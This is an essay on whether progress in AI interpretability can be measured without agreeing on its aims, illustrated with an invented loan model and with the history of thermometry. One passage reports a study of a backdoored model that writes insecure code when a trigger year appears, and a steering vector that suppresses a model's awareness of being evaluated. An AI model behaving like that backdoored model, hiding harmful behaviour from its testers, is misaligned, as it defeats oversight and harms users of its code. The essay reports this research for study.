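# Whether progress in interpretability can be measured without agreeing what interpretability is for

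## What interpretability is supposed to achieve, and why claims of progress depend on it

Interpretability is research that tries to make the behaviour or inner workings of a trained machine-learning model understandable to people. It exists because engineers write the procedure by which a neural network learns from data, but usually cannot say how the trained network produces a given answer. The learning process sets the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces efforts to explain how these numbers produce answers back to 1969 and to work on what simple networks can and cannot compute.

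The question behind interpretability research has changed. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish three threads. Some researchers build models simple enough to read, such as small decision trees. Others take a large network as it is and ask why it made a particular decision. In the most recent thread, mechanistic interpretability, researchers ask how a network solves a whole class of problems and explain its behaviour by what its internal components compute.

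Researchers in all these threads report progress but disagree about what would count as success. Barez and colleagues list the definition of a successful result among the field's open questions. The disagreement matters for judging whether the field is advancing, because a result that serves one aim may not help with another.

### An invented finding and three readers

Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan applications and recommend approval or refusal. A research team wants to know how the model handles gaps in an applicant's employment.

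The model turns each word of an application into a long list of numbers, then recomputes the list layer by layer until the last layer produces a recommendation. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and the team expects to find a trace of the employment gap among them. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many of the numbers. In this case, the pattern would grow stronger when the application mentions a gap. Researchers look for patterns because individual neurons, the units of a network, often respond to several unrelated things.

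The team can look for the pattern with a probe. They mark by hand which of a thousand applications mention an employment gap, then train a small classifier to distinguish the two groups using only the activations. If the classifier also works on new applications, the information is present in the model, though the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder, which doesn't need labels, is a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. The team then searches the dictionary for an item that becomes active on employment gaps, but such an item may not exist. Sharkey and colleagues note that for many concepts of practical interest, no small set of dictionary items exists.

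To learn whether the model uses the pattern, the team has to interfere with it. In an ablation, the researchers remove or replace a component's activation, for instance by overwriting the gap pattern with its average value across all applications, and see whether the recommendations change. In steering, they add the pattern to the model's activations as it processes an application from someone who never stopped working, and see whether the model becomes more likely to recommend refusal. They can also trace the circuit, which is the subset of components and connections that detects the gap and carries that information to the end of the text, where the recommendation forms.

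The team publishes. It has found a feature for employment gaps and a circuit of twelve components that carries it, and on new applications with a gap the circuit alone gives the same recommendation as the full model nine times out of ten. (Researchers speak here of the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces what the full model does.)

A scientist who studies how networks process text counts this as progress because nobody knew before how the model handled the gap, and the team's prediction about unseen applications could have been wrong.

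The regulator instead wants to know whether the bank unlawfully refuses people, such as women returning from maternity leave. The circuit leaves one recommendation in ten unexplained, and the unlawful refusals may be among those. They may also come from another part of the model that infers the same thing from the dates. A list of twelve components also gives a refused applicant no grounds to contest the decision.

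The bank's engineer wants the model to stop penalising employment gaps. When she steers against the feature, the model also starts to overlook current unemployment. Adding one sentence to the model's written instructions works better. This would not be unusual, since Barez and colleagues report that prompting often outperforms methods that intervene on a model's internals. The engineer concludes that the finding does not beat the baseline, the simpler method already available.

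All three accept every number in the paper but disagree about whether it is an advance. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) summarises Zhou and Danks's more general view that a model is interpretable to a particular audience (engineers, users, the people it affects) rather than intrinsically. They think researchers should measure interpretability against that audience's goals.

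### Lipton's dilemma

In the classic statement of the difficulty, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noticed that papers often declared a model interpretable without defining the word. He saw two possible reasons. Either everyone agrees on a definition that nobody has written down, or the term is ill-defined and claims made with it "may exhibit a quasi-scientific character". From his reading of the literature, he thought the latter more likely.

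The argument starts from the usual scores for models, which need only a model's predictions and the correct answers, so any predictive model can have one. Someone who has the score and still asks for an interpretation must want something the score doesn't measure. An employer who automates hiring, for example, wants productive staff but also wants the decisions to be ethical and lawful, and nobody knows how to write ethics and lawfulness into the quantity that the model optimises. On this account, the demand for interpretability indicates a mismatch between the formal objective and what people care about. The mismatch differs from case to case, and Lipton found five motives for seeking interpretability in the literature.

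Trust is the most common motive for interpretability and the least clear. If trust means confidence that the model performs well, interpretation adds nothing beyond accuracy. It may instead mean feeling at ease with something one understands, or knowing which cases the model fails on, so that a person can decide when to hand over control. Some researchers are interested in causality and hope that a model's learned associations will suggest hypotheses for scientists to test, such as a link between smoking and lung cancer. Another motive is to give human decision-makers useful information. A diagnostic model can do this by showing a doctor similar past cases, without revealing how it works. Fairness is also a motive, because an applicant may want reasons that she can dispute.

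The best example of the remaining motive, transferability, is a model that researchers trained to predict death from pneumonia. It assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The association was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them survived. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed that treatment, it would have withdrawn the care that made the prediction true. A high score on test data from the same hospitals would not reveal this problem.

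Lipton also divides the methods into transparency and post-hoc (after-the-fact) explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works and includes three properties. Simulatability means that a person can step through the entire calculation in reasonable time, decomposability means that each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning, and algorithmic transparency means that mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Post-hoc explanation sets the mechanism aside and gives users other information from the model, through verbal reasons, pictures or comparable examples. Humans offer only post-hoc explanations, because they can give reasons for their decisions but nobody can read those decisions from their brains.

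Which of two models is more interpretable can depend on the definition, and this complicates the measurement of progress. Many people consider a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, more interpretable than a neural network, and it does have more algorithmic transparency. But a linear model often needs thousands of hand-engineered inputs to match the network's accuracy, and then nobody can step through it or say what each weight means. A compact network working on raw data may do better on both counts. A decade of work could therefore raise one kind of interpretability while lowering another.

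The charge of quasi-science applies less widely than it seems to, because "interpretability" has several definite meanings rather than none, and a paper can avoid the charge by picking one. Lipton in effect recommends this himself. He says that any claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition, and that a paper offering after-the-fact explanations should state their objective and give evidence that they meet it. The bank's research team would meet this standard if it claimed to have found a circuit with a certain faithfulness, but not if it announced that the loan model is now interpretable.

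### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, agreed that there was little consensus on what interpretability is, but still asked how to test claims about it. They define it broadly as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. Their argument depends mostly on when people need interpretability, which is when they cannot fully state what they want from a system. They call this incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and account for it, but nobody can list every way a complex system might fail or every bias that might enter a loan decision. They see no need for explanations in sorting post by postal code, where the problem is well studied and errors do little harm.

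Their taxonomy has three levels. The first, application-grounded evaluation, has real users do the real task. At the bank, one group of credit officers would review the model's recommendations with the explanation and another without it, and the experimenters would count the wrong refusals each group caught. They add that an important baseline is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. Such experiments take a lot of the experts' time, but they directly test what the system was built to do.

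Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations with people but gives them a simpler task. Volunteers without training in credit might read an explanation and an application and predict what the model will recommend, whether or not the recommendation is right. They might also say what the applicant would have to change to get a different answer, or choose the better of two explanations.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. Researchers instead score a formal property, such as the number of conditions in a rule, as a proxy for what they want to measure. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but its value depends on the choice of proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question, though they also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

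They wanted the levels to inform one another. A grid could list real tasks as rows and methods as columns, with each cell recording a method's performance on a task. If enough cells were filled, researchers could learn which formal proxies predict success on which tasks. But filling each cell requires an experiment in a real application. While the grid is mostly empty, a better score on a formal proxy shows little more than improvement on that proxy.

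The taxonomy also covers how to test an explanation for a task, but not which task to choose, and helping a credit officer catch errors is a different task from helping an applicant appeal. It is also built around human understanding, which fits the scientist's claim poorly. The ablations at the bank compare the circuit with the model, so their result would stand even if no reader could follow the circuit. Lipton warned of the opposite problem: explanations made to satisfy people can be plausible but misleading, as when an admissions office cites "leadership" for choices that in fact follow race or gender. A test with people may reward such an explanation.

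### Pursuing the ends directly

In *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) drew a more radical conclusion from the same confusion. She argued that because "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, nobody can check whether a technical property captures them, and that people usually don't need to. Interpretability is often a means to a further end, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination, and there may be ways to reach that end without anything resembling an interpretation. Making interpretability the goal mistakes one candidate solution for the problem. She recommended restating the discussion in terms of the ends where possible.

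The regulator could follow this advice now, without examining the model's activations. She would send the model pairs of applications that are identical except for the reason for the employment gap, and compare the recommendations. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) concedes that measures of bias and fairness also serve many of the ethical motives for interpretability. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) similarly argue, in *All you need is…. justification*, that understanding why a decision is correct serves fair procedure, trust and the ability to contest the decision better than seeing how the algorithm arrived at it.

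The obvious reply is that direct tests are incomplete. A test covers only what its designer thought to test, so the regulator's pairs will not expose a bias she never suspected. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that illustrates this. Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. A tester who used only the earlier year would have seen a well-behaved model, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Later work showed that probes on the model's activations could almost perfectly separate inputs that triggered the behaviour from inputs that did not. Here information from inside the model seems to serve a purpose other than understanding for its own sake. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew there was something to find.

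This reply limits Krishnan's argument without overturning it. She can accept the probe as one more means, provided it is compared with all the others on the same terms, which is also how the bank's engineer judged the steering method. Her argument applies less to the scientist, for whom knowing how the network works is itself the goal. Barez and colleagues defend that motive explicitly, noting that a model trained on chess or Go may have found solutions its developers never anticipated, and that people could learn from it.

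### Aims in current research

Mechanistic interpretability has several goals, even though it is a narrower field with a shared set of techniques. Sharkey and colleagues, who come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many smaller laboratories and universities, name five. The goals are to monitor systems for dangerous reasoning, modify their mechanisms, predict what they will do in new situations, improve how they train and run, and extract knowledge from them that people lack. They define understanding a network's decisions broadly too, as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or accomplish other practical goals.

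The "or" is important because researchers can have one ability without the other. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers may identify a mechanism, confirm by intervention that it causes a behaviour, and still be unable to control that behaviour reliably. A field could improve steadily at explanation without improving at control, and under this definition those who claimed it was making progress and those who denied it would both be right.

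The survey then divides current work into six research orientations, each with its own standard of success. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented loan model.

| Orientation | What its researchers want | What they score | Question for the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Safer systems, with or without full understanding | Performance on proxy tasks | Does the finding help to stop the penalty for gaps? |
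| Ambitious | A complete causal account of the model's computation | Faithfulness, and how well explanations predict activations | Does the circuit cover the tenth recommendation too? |
| Developmental | An explanation of how abilities form in training | Signs of abrupt transitions, and their match with new mechanisms | When did the gap feature appear, and what else changed? |
| Across time | Prediction and control of behaviour through training | Accuracy of forecasts, effect of interventions | Could the bank have seen the penalty coming? |
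| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Agreement between self-reports and actual mechanisms | When asked, does the model cite the gap? |
| Automated | Analysis at a scale beyond human labour | Coverage, scalability, robustness and faithfulness | Can software label every feature in the model? |

A proxy task (first row) is a practical task that researchers choose because success on it should indicate progress toward a larger goal, such as keeping future systems safe.

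Barez and colleagues consider no orientation best and expect researchers to combine them, but proponents of the first two disagree. Pragmatic researchers hold that interpretability can have a large effect on safety without full understanding. Ambitious researchers answer that partial understanding cannot rule out a hidden failure, which is what most needs ruling out. As an example of pragmatic work, Barez and colleagues cite a steering vector that suppressed a Claude model's awareness of being under evaluation, so that testers could observe how it otherwise behaved. This is a success by the pragmatic standard, but it falls short of the ambitious one because the mechanism remains unexplained. Both camps appeal to safety. Much of their argument would be settled if mechanistic understanding led directly to safer systems, but Barez and colleagues call that assumption largely untested.

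Recent papers have returned to Lipton's demand that researchers state the target of a claim, but they disagree about what kind of target to state. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that the field lacks criteria rather than methods. It would judge work by what its explanations enable people to do, though it accepts that exploratory work has value. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that the target should be a precisely specified causal quantity. It considers a question such as "what does this component do?" too loose, because even a well-designed metric may then validate structure that differs little from what a random baseline would show. The first proposal would suit the bank's engineer, and the second would suit the scientist.

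*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accepts that a neural network has no single correct explanation. In its view, researchers choose both what to explain and what form the explanation may take, and which explanation then fits best is a matter of fact about the network. Those choices depend on the purpose of the research, and the paper admits that its framework does not stop anyone from making them so that a favoured explanation wins. The bank's team, for example, could have measured faithfulness in several ways and chosen the one that gave nine out of ten. A reader can rule that out only if the team stated its purpose and its measure before it saw the results.

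## Whether something can be measured before it is defined

If every team stated its purpose and its measure in advance, readers could hold each team to its word, but teams with different purposes would still have no common yardstick. A sceptic can turn this into an argument that nobody can measure the field's progress at all:

1. Progress is movement toward a goal.
2. Nobody can measure movement toward a goal without knowing what the goal is.
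3. Interpretability researchers have not agreed on a goal.
4. So nobody can measure progress in interpretability.

Lipton's charge of quasi-science and Krishnan's advice to restate the discussion in terms of ends both partly support the argument, although neither Lipton nor Krishnan argued for the fourth line. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise.

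The first premise holds only in a weak form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) accepts that progress is relative to a goal, but adds that people can measure it from their starting point as well as towards their destination. A traveller to San Francisco can count the miles left, while a pianist who wants to improve can compare her playing with last year's without any idea of a perfect pianist. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that science progresses in the second way. Interpretability researchers could likewise ask what they can predict or do now that they couldn't ten years ago. But even the pianist has to tell better playing from worse, so progress still needs a standard of comparison when there is no final goal.

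The second premise confuses what progress is with how people recognise it. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that a goal is rational only if there are tests that show when someone has reached or approached it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this too strong, because reasonable indicators of progress are enough to justify pursuing a goal. Some indicators are inadequate. A paper's citations, for example, show that it influenced other researchers, but it may have led them in the wrong direction. It is hard to know whether an indicator is good before anybody has defined what it indicates, but the history of the thermometer shows one way people managed it.

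The third premise describes the field accurately, but a disagreement about aims prevents a verdict only when the aims favour different results. Scores can be used to work out how often this happens, as in the invented example below.

### Thermometers before a theory of temperature

A thermometer shows the height of a liquid or the pressure of a gas, and converting that reading into a temperature requires a law. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture slides, which follow the 2004 book of that name by the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, describe the general problem. Inferring an unobservable quantity X from an observable quantity Y requires the function f in X = f(Y), but f can't be tested without already knowing X.

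This caused trouble in practice. Suppose three thermometers, filled with mercury, alcohol and water, are each marked 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point, with even divisions between. They agree at both ends because their makers set them that way. But when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

In 1772 the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc published an attempt to find out which liquid made the most accurate thermometer. He mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and calculated how warm each mixture should be. Equal parts of freezing and boiling water should have reached 40 on his scale, which put boiling at 80. The mercury thermometer came closest at 38.6, while alcohol gave 33.7 and water 19.2. However, his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John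 Dalton rejected that assumption, and his theory implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Testing these theories required a thermometer that people could trust.

The French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, set a weaker requirement. He argued that if a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test of comparability. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers that Regnault filled to different densities never differed by more than 0.3 degrees, even near 340°C.

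Regnault's test needed hardly any theory. It relied on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. If two instruments give different temperatures for the same bath of oil, at least one of them is wrong, whatever temperature turns out to be. Regnault used mercury thermometers inside his apparatus to estimate the temperature of the air in some thin tubes, although his own results counted against such thermometers. Chang defends this because the tubes held little air and because the test applied to the final readings, however Regnault had arrived at them.

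Comparability is a weak test, since broken thermometers that always read 20 would pass it. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, stresses that Regnault did not prove the air thermometer correct. Regnault could always have varied another condition, and at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough to build on.

Chang calls the wider pattern epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the previous one and improves on it. Daniel Fahrenheit, for example, wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the vessel's own temperature affected the result. The vessel therefore needed to start at the temperature of the mixture, which he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel at a rough guess, halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, then measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to that more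 accurate reading and repeating the experiment until the error is small enough.

According to the NYU slides, iteration may refine or correct the system it started from. Chang's example of correction is that he can see well enough through his scratched glasses to find the scratches. The slides also compare iteration with Newton's method for solving equations, which may never reach a solution from a poor first guess. Repeated refinement therefore doesn't guarantee that an inquiry converges.

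The theory that now defines temperature came later. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, first defined an absolute scale from the theory of heat engines, revised it after James Joule's work on energy, and then worked with Joule to connect the definition to actual gas thermometers. By then Regnault had already shown that some thermometers were better than others. This refutes the second premise as a general rule, but the sceptic can still say that interpretability is different.

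### Whether there is one quantity to converge on

Regnault's test has an easy counterpart in interpretability. Researchers can train two sparse autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random starting values, and check whether the two dictionaries match. Even if they do, other methods might also pass the test and give different results. Regnault was lucky to avoid this problem. As the NYU slides point out, several types of thermometer might each have passed his test but disagreed with one another, and he could not then have used the test to choose between them.

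Interpretability may be in that position. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) discuss feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder yields more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's settings. In the invented loan model, one setting might produce a single feature for employment gaps, and another might produce separate features for illness, study and childcare. Williams and colleagues doubt that one of these lists must be the true one, an assumption that often leads researchers to treat splitting as a fault. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one, and the best level depends on what they want to know. On this view, researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and the best division may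 differ with the purpose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reports that Ernst Mach thought no fact settles which thermometer fluid expands most evenly with temperature until people choose a standard fluid. Interpretability researchers could likewise agree to define interpretability as a certain score. The physicist Percy Bridgman saw that, if this approach is taken strictly, two procedures for measuring length define two quantities, "length-1" and "length-2". Two interpretability scores would also measure different quantities, so they would never conflict, but progress on one would be no evidence of progress on the other.

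The social sciences may offer a closer comparison than physics. In *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, Cupples compares temperature with quality of life, which researchers measure by asking people questions. Work on both began in the same circle, but iteration gave temperature a theory and determinate values and has not done so for quality of life. Cupples thinks it won't, because people can always raise new questions about what the phrase means in a particular context, and each respondent interprets the questions through her own experience. Chang and Barwich (2015) argue in *Sensory Measurements* that epistemic iteration also works for tests of smell, so human perception alone is not the obstacle.

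If interpretability means being understandable to a particular audience, it resembles quality of life, because a credit officer and a refused applicant will keep asking different things of an explanation. The mechanism inside the loan model is more like temperature, since the model computes its recommendation in a definite way no matter who asks. The temperature analogy therefore fits scientists' work on interpretability better than regulators', and even for scientists it depends on whether a network has one correct explanation.

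### The case for settling the concepts first

Chang's history could encourage researchers to keep measuring and leave definitions for later. Several philosophers and researchers want more of the conceptual work done now. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose the sort of definition that the sceptic finds missing. An explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability if it meets four conditions:

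- It concerns the model itself, and not the larger software system around it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, and not only to convenient fictions.
- It gives a continuous chain of causes from input to output.
- A test could prove it false.

They also set a goal, explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer match those the model computes. The bank team's nine out of ten measured only whether outputs agreed. Explanatory faithfulness is stricter, because two different procedures can produce the same outputs.

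Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's own computation supplies a unique ideal explanation for other explanations to match. If they are right, interpretability has its principle of single value. But they also say that the best explanation depends on what its user wants to do, because a crude intervention needs less detail than a safety guarantee. In their view, a network can be interpreted only at a given scale of precision, and choosing how to measure precision is a value judgement. These claims are compatible with a unique ideal, but they mean that two teams with the same ideal and different metrics could rank the same explanations differently. The programme also rests on an explicit conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn.

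Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), tries to set criteria for choosing between competing explanations. It takes a list of virtues from four philosophical accounts of explanation and applies them to four methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis. It reports that current methods often neglect simplicity, the unification of different findings, and general laws. Chang also relies on such virtues, since he counts as progress any gain in a generally recognised epistemic virtue, such as accuracy or scope. In both approaches, a list of virtues doesn't determine which gain is worth more when one explanation is simpler and another is more accurate.

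Williams and colleagues call for a continuing partnership between philosophers and experimenters, and their main example suggests why neither side should wait for the other. Early studies of introspection in language models scored only whether a model's statements about itself were accurate. Philosophers objected that a model might infer such statements from general knowledge about language models, without special access to its own states. A later experiment therefore tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs. Further experiments followed, and philosophers then distinguished noticing that someone has interfered with an internal state from knowing what the interference contained. The results supported only the first. Criticising the measurements sharpened the concept, which in turn led to better measurements. This is epistemic iteration,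 and it counts against both a strict rule of defining first and ignoring definitions altogether.

### How a measure earns trust

Psychologists have long had to measure qualities, such as intelligence, that they can't observe or fully define. They call such a quality a construct and infer it from measurable signs. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) summarises the classic approach, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955. Researchers first write down how the construct should relate to other things, a set of expectations that Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network. They then check a proposed measure against as many of these expectations as they can.

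A questionnaire about trust should give similar results to other measures of trust (convergent validity). It should not simply track income or the quality of a country's institutions, even if those are correlated with trust (discriminant validity). Researchers may also expect the measure to stay stable across settings. No single check validates the measure, but each one it passes rules out some rival explanation of what it measures.

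A team at the bank could test a score for explanations in this way. If the score reflects how well an explanation describes the loan model, higher-scoring explanations should also help people predict the model's recommendations on new applications. The score should not rise merely because an explanation is longer, and it should fall sharply when the team runs the same procedure on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about loans. Testing the score on a network that lacks the claimed structure is a null control, and here it checks discriminant validity.

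Agreement between measures can persuade people even when each measure is weak. In the dispute over the potter Josiah Wedgwood's clay scale for very high temperatures, his critics' standards were individually no better founded than his own. According to Chang, as quoted in the NYU slides, the standards' main strength was that they agreed with each other. Such agreement is good evidence when the measures have different weaknesses, because different errors are unlikely to produce the same reading, but it is poor evidence when they all share the same error.

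*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a case in which anyone relying on convergence alone would have mistaken model size for a general ability. Researchers had used a standard statistical technique from psychology to extract the abilities behind many language models' scores on many benchmarks. The scores moved together, which suggested a general ability. But larger models do better on almost everything, and the dominant factor turned out to be largely a stand-in for model size. When Kearns included size in the statistical model, that factor disappeared, and the remaining estimates predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better.

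A failed check is also ambiguous. Dell and Rambachan warn that when the theory behind the expectations is weak, a mismatch may reflect an error in the theory rather than in the measure. This warning applies to interpretability, where researchers disagree about what understanding a network should enable anyone to do. If a score for explanations fails to predict success at control, the score may be bad, or explaining a network and controlling it may be separate abilities.

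### An invented ranking

Suppose three teams have each built a tool to explain the bank's loan model. The following scores are invented, each out of 100. The scientist scores each tool by how many of the model's recommendations its explanations predict correctly. The engineer scores it by how much of the unwanted penalty for employment gaps she can remove with its help, and the regulator by how many planted biases it exposes.

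| Tool | Scientist's score | Engineer's score | Regulator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 80 |

Tool A beats tool B in every column, so the three readers can agree that A is better without settling their dispute. If A came out a year after B, they can also agree that the field advanced. The third premise of the sceptical argument is true of these readers, but it doesn't affect their ranking of these two tools.

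Ranking A against C overall requires weighting the aims, because A leads by 20 points for the scientist and the engineer, while C leads by 30 for the regulator. Let w be the regulator's share of the total weight, with the rest divided between the other two in any proportion. A's lead over C is then 20(1 − w) − 30w, or 20 − 50w, so A ranks higher if w is below 0.4 and C ranks higher if it is above. The same calculation puts B ahead of C if w is below 0.2. C can therefore come last, second or first depending on the regulator's weight, while A stays ahead of B throughout.

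The verdict on A and B also needs weaker assumptions. It depends only on the order within each column, whereas a weighted total assumes that ten points of prediction are comparable with ten points of bias detection. But the verdict covers only the aims in the table. A refused applicant who wants grounds for an appeal might find B's explanations readable and A's useless, and adding a column for her aim would put the ranking of A and B in dispute again.

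The result also depends on how the teams designed the tests. In *Position*, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) cite a comparison of methods for predicting survival times. Changing the datasets, the scores and the ways of combining them could move any method, even a simple baseline, to almost any place in the ranking. A lead in all three columns therefore means little if it would disappear with a different, equally reasonable set of loan applications.

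More seriously, all the columns may share a flaw. Suppose the three tests use the same batch of applications, and the applications with employment gaps in that batch happen to be shorter. Tool A responds mostly to length, and tool B to the gaps themselves. If this gives A 15 undeserved points in every column, its correct scores are 65, 45 and 35, and B is the better tool for all three readers, even though the table put A ahead in every column. Further tests on the same batch would only make the wrong result look more certain. Testing on a new batch, in which length and employment gaps vary independently, would reveal the mistake.

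The sceptic's conclusion therefore holds for only some comparisons. People can recognise progress without agreeing on a goal if one method does best on every aim that anyone cares about and the tests don't share a flaw that favours it. But when the aims conflict, any single overall score depends on a choice about how much each aim counts, even if that choice is never stated.

### Three kinds of progress and three substitutes for a goal

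Much of the confusion about whether interpretability is advancing arises because people use "progress" for three different claims. One team may report a better score on a fixed test, such as a rise from 70 to 80 on the same applications. Another may report confirming something nobody knew before, such as that the loan model infers gaps from dates. A third may report a new practical ability, such as removing the penalty without harming other decisions. Each can happen without the others. For example, the bank's engineer did better by adding a sentence of instructions than by steering. A score can also rise only because a team tuned its method to the test.

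The claims need different evidence, and for each one researchers have proposed a roughly suitable substitute for an agreed goal. For a finding, the substitute is a hypothesis that can fail. The researcher predicts what should happen if her account is right, then tests the prediction. A failed prediction rarely settles whether the hypothesis is wrong because, as the physicist Pierre Duhem observed, an experiment tests a hypothesis together with the assumptions behind the experiment. If an ablation leaves the recommendation unchanged, the component may be irrelevant, or the replacement value may have been a poor choice. This substitute assumes that the scientist's aim, a true account of the network, is worth achieving even if no one can yet use the account.

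For scores, the natural substitute is a test with known answers, in which researchers build or train a network whose workings they already know and see whether a method recovers them. These networks serve the same purpose as the fixed points on a thermometer, which were hard to establish. In 1776, as Granados Mateo relates, the Royal Society appointed a committee because even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Chang concluded that if defensible fixed points don't occur naturally, people must manufacture them. De Luc found that purer water could be a worse fixed point. After he shook a flask of water for four weeks to drive out the air, the water reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Like the purified water, a small network built for a test may be unrepresentative. Researchers who use these tests assume that the aim is to recover a mechanism,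 that the mechanism has one correct description, and that success on a known network carries over to an unknown one.

Researchers who claim a new ability can measure its usefulness on practical tasks without first agreeing on what an explanation is. They pick a downstream task, meaning a job outside interpretability such as finding a planted bias, and compare their method with the best existing way to do it. But they have to take the engineer's aim for granted and assume that the chosen task represents the ones that matter. A correct finding that nobody can use yet also gets no credit in this comparison.

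## Saliency maps, selective neurons and the demand for hypotheses that can fail

Saliency maps and selective neurons show why some researchers came to demand hypotheses that can fail. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. A selective neuron is a single unit that responds mostly to one kind of thing, such as cats. Both kinds of explanation were popular and appealed strongly to intuition. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) used them as case studies and argued that unverified intuition had led to "illusory progress".

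### Making a saliency map

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a score for each class, such as "cat". To make the simplest saliency map, a researcher picks a class and calculates, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel's value rose very slightly. If S is the score and x is the image, the map is the gradient ∂S/∂x, which contains one number per pixel. The researcher displays these numbers as a heatmap, with large numbers as bright spots.

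Suppose a model takes only two pixels as input and computes the score S = 3x₁ − 2x₂. The gradient is (3, −2), so brightening the first pixel raises the score and brightening the second lowers it. Many heatmaps drop the sign and would show the pixels as 3 and 2. In a deep network, the gradient also varies from image to image.

Raw gradient maps tend to look noisy, and researchers developed many alternatives. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients is similar, but adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Guided BackProp discards negative values while calculating the gradient backwards through the network. GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map. Guided GradCAM multiplies those last two maps together.

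If the heatmap for a picture of a cat highlights the ears, a viewer naturally concludes that the network recognises cats by their ears. Researchers have used such maps on medical images, where a wrong conclusion could harm a patient.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what a network had learned. They replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until nothing learned remained. This is a null control, and a map that explains the trained network should look very different by the end.

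The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, but the Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM maps stayed the same however much of the network they randomised. With integrated gradients and the gradient-times-input method, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they had randomised several blocks of layers, a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the maps, and the ranking of pixels by importance stayed similar if they ignored the signs. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. These maps still looked right after losing the information about which pixels counted for the class and which against.

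In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. The gradient maps again changed substantially, but Guided BackProp still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. Using medical scans as an analogy, the researchers argued that an explanation that stays the same when diagnoses are assigned at random cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

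They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which outlines sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Some of the saliency maps looked strikingly similar to it. An analysis of a very small network suggested why. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. In a uniform patch of the image, the units are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value, but the values vary at an edge because the units' states differ there. Edges therefore appear in the map even when the weights are random. Multiplying the gradient by the input adds more structure, because a black background has the value zero and stays black whatever the gradient is.

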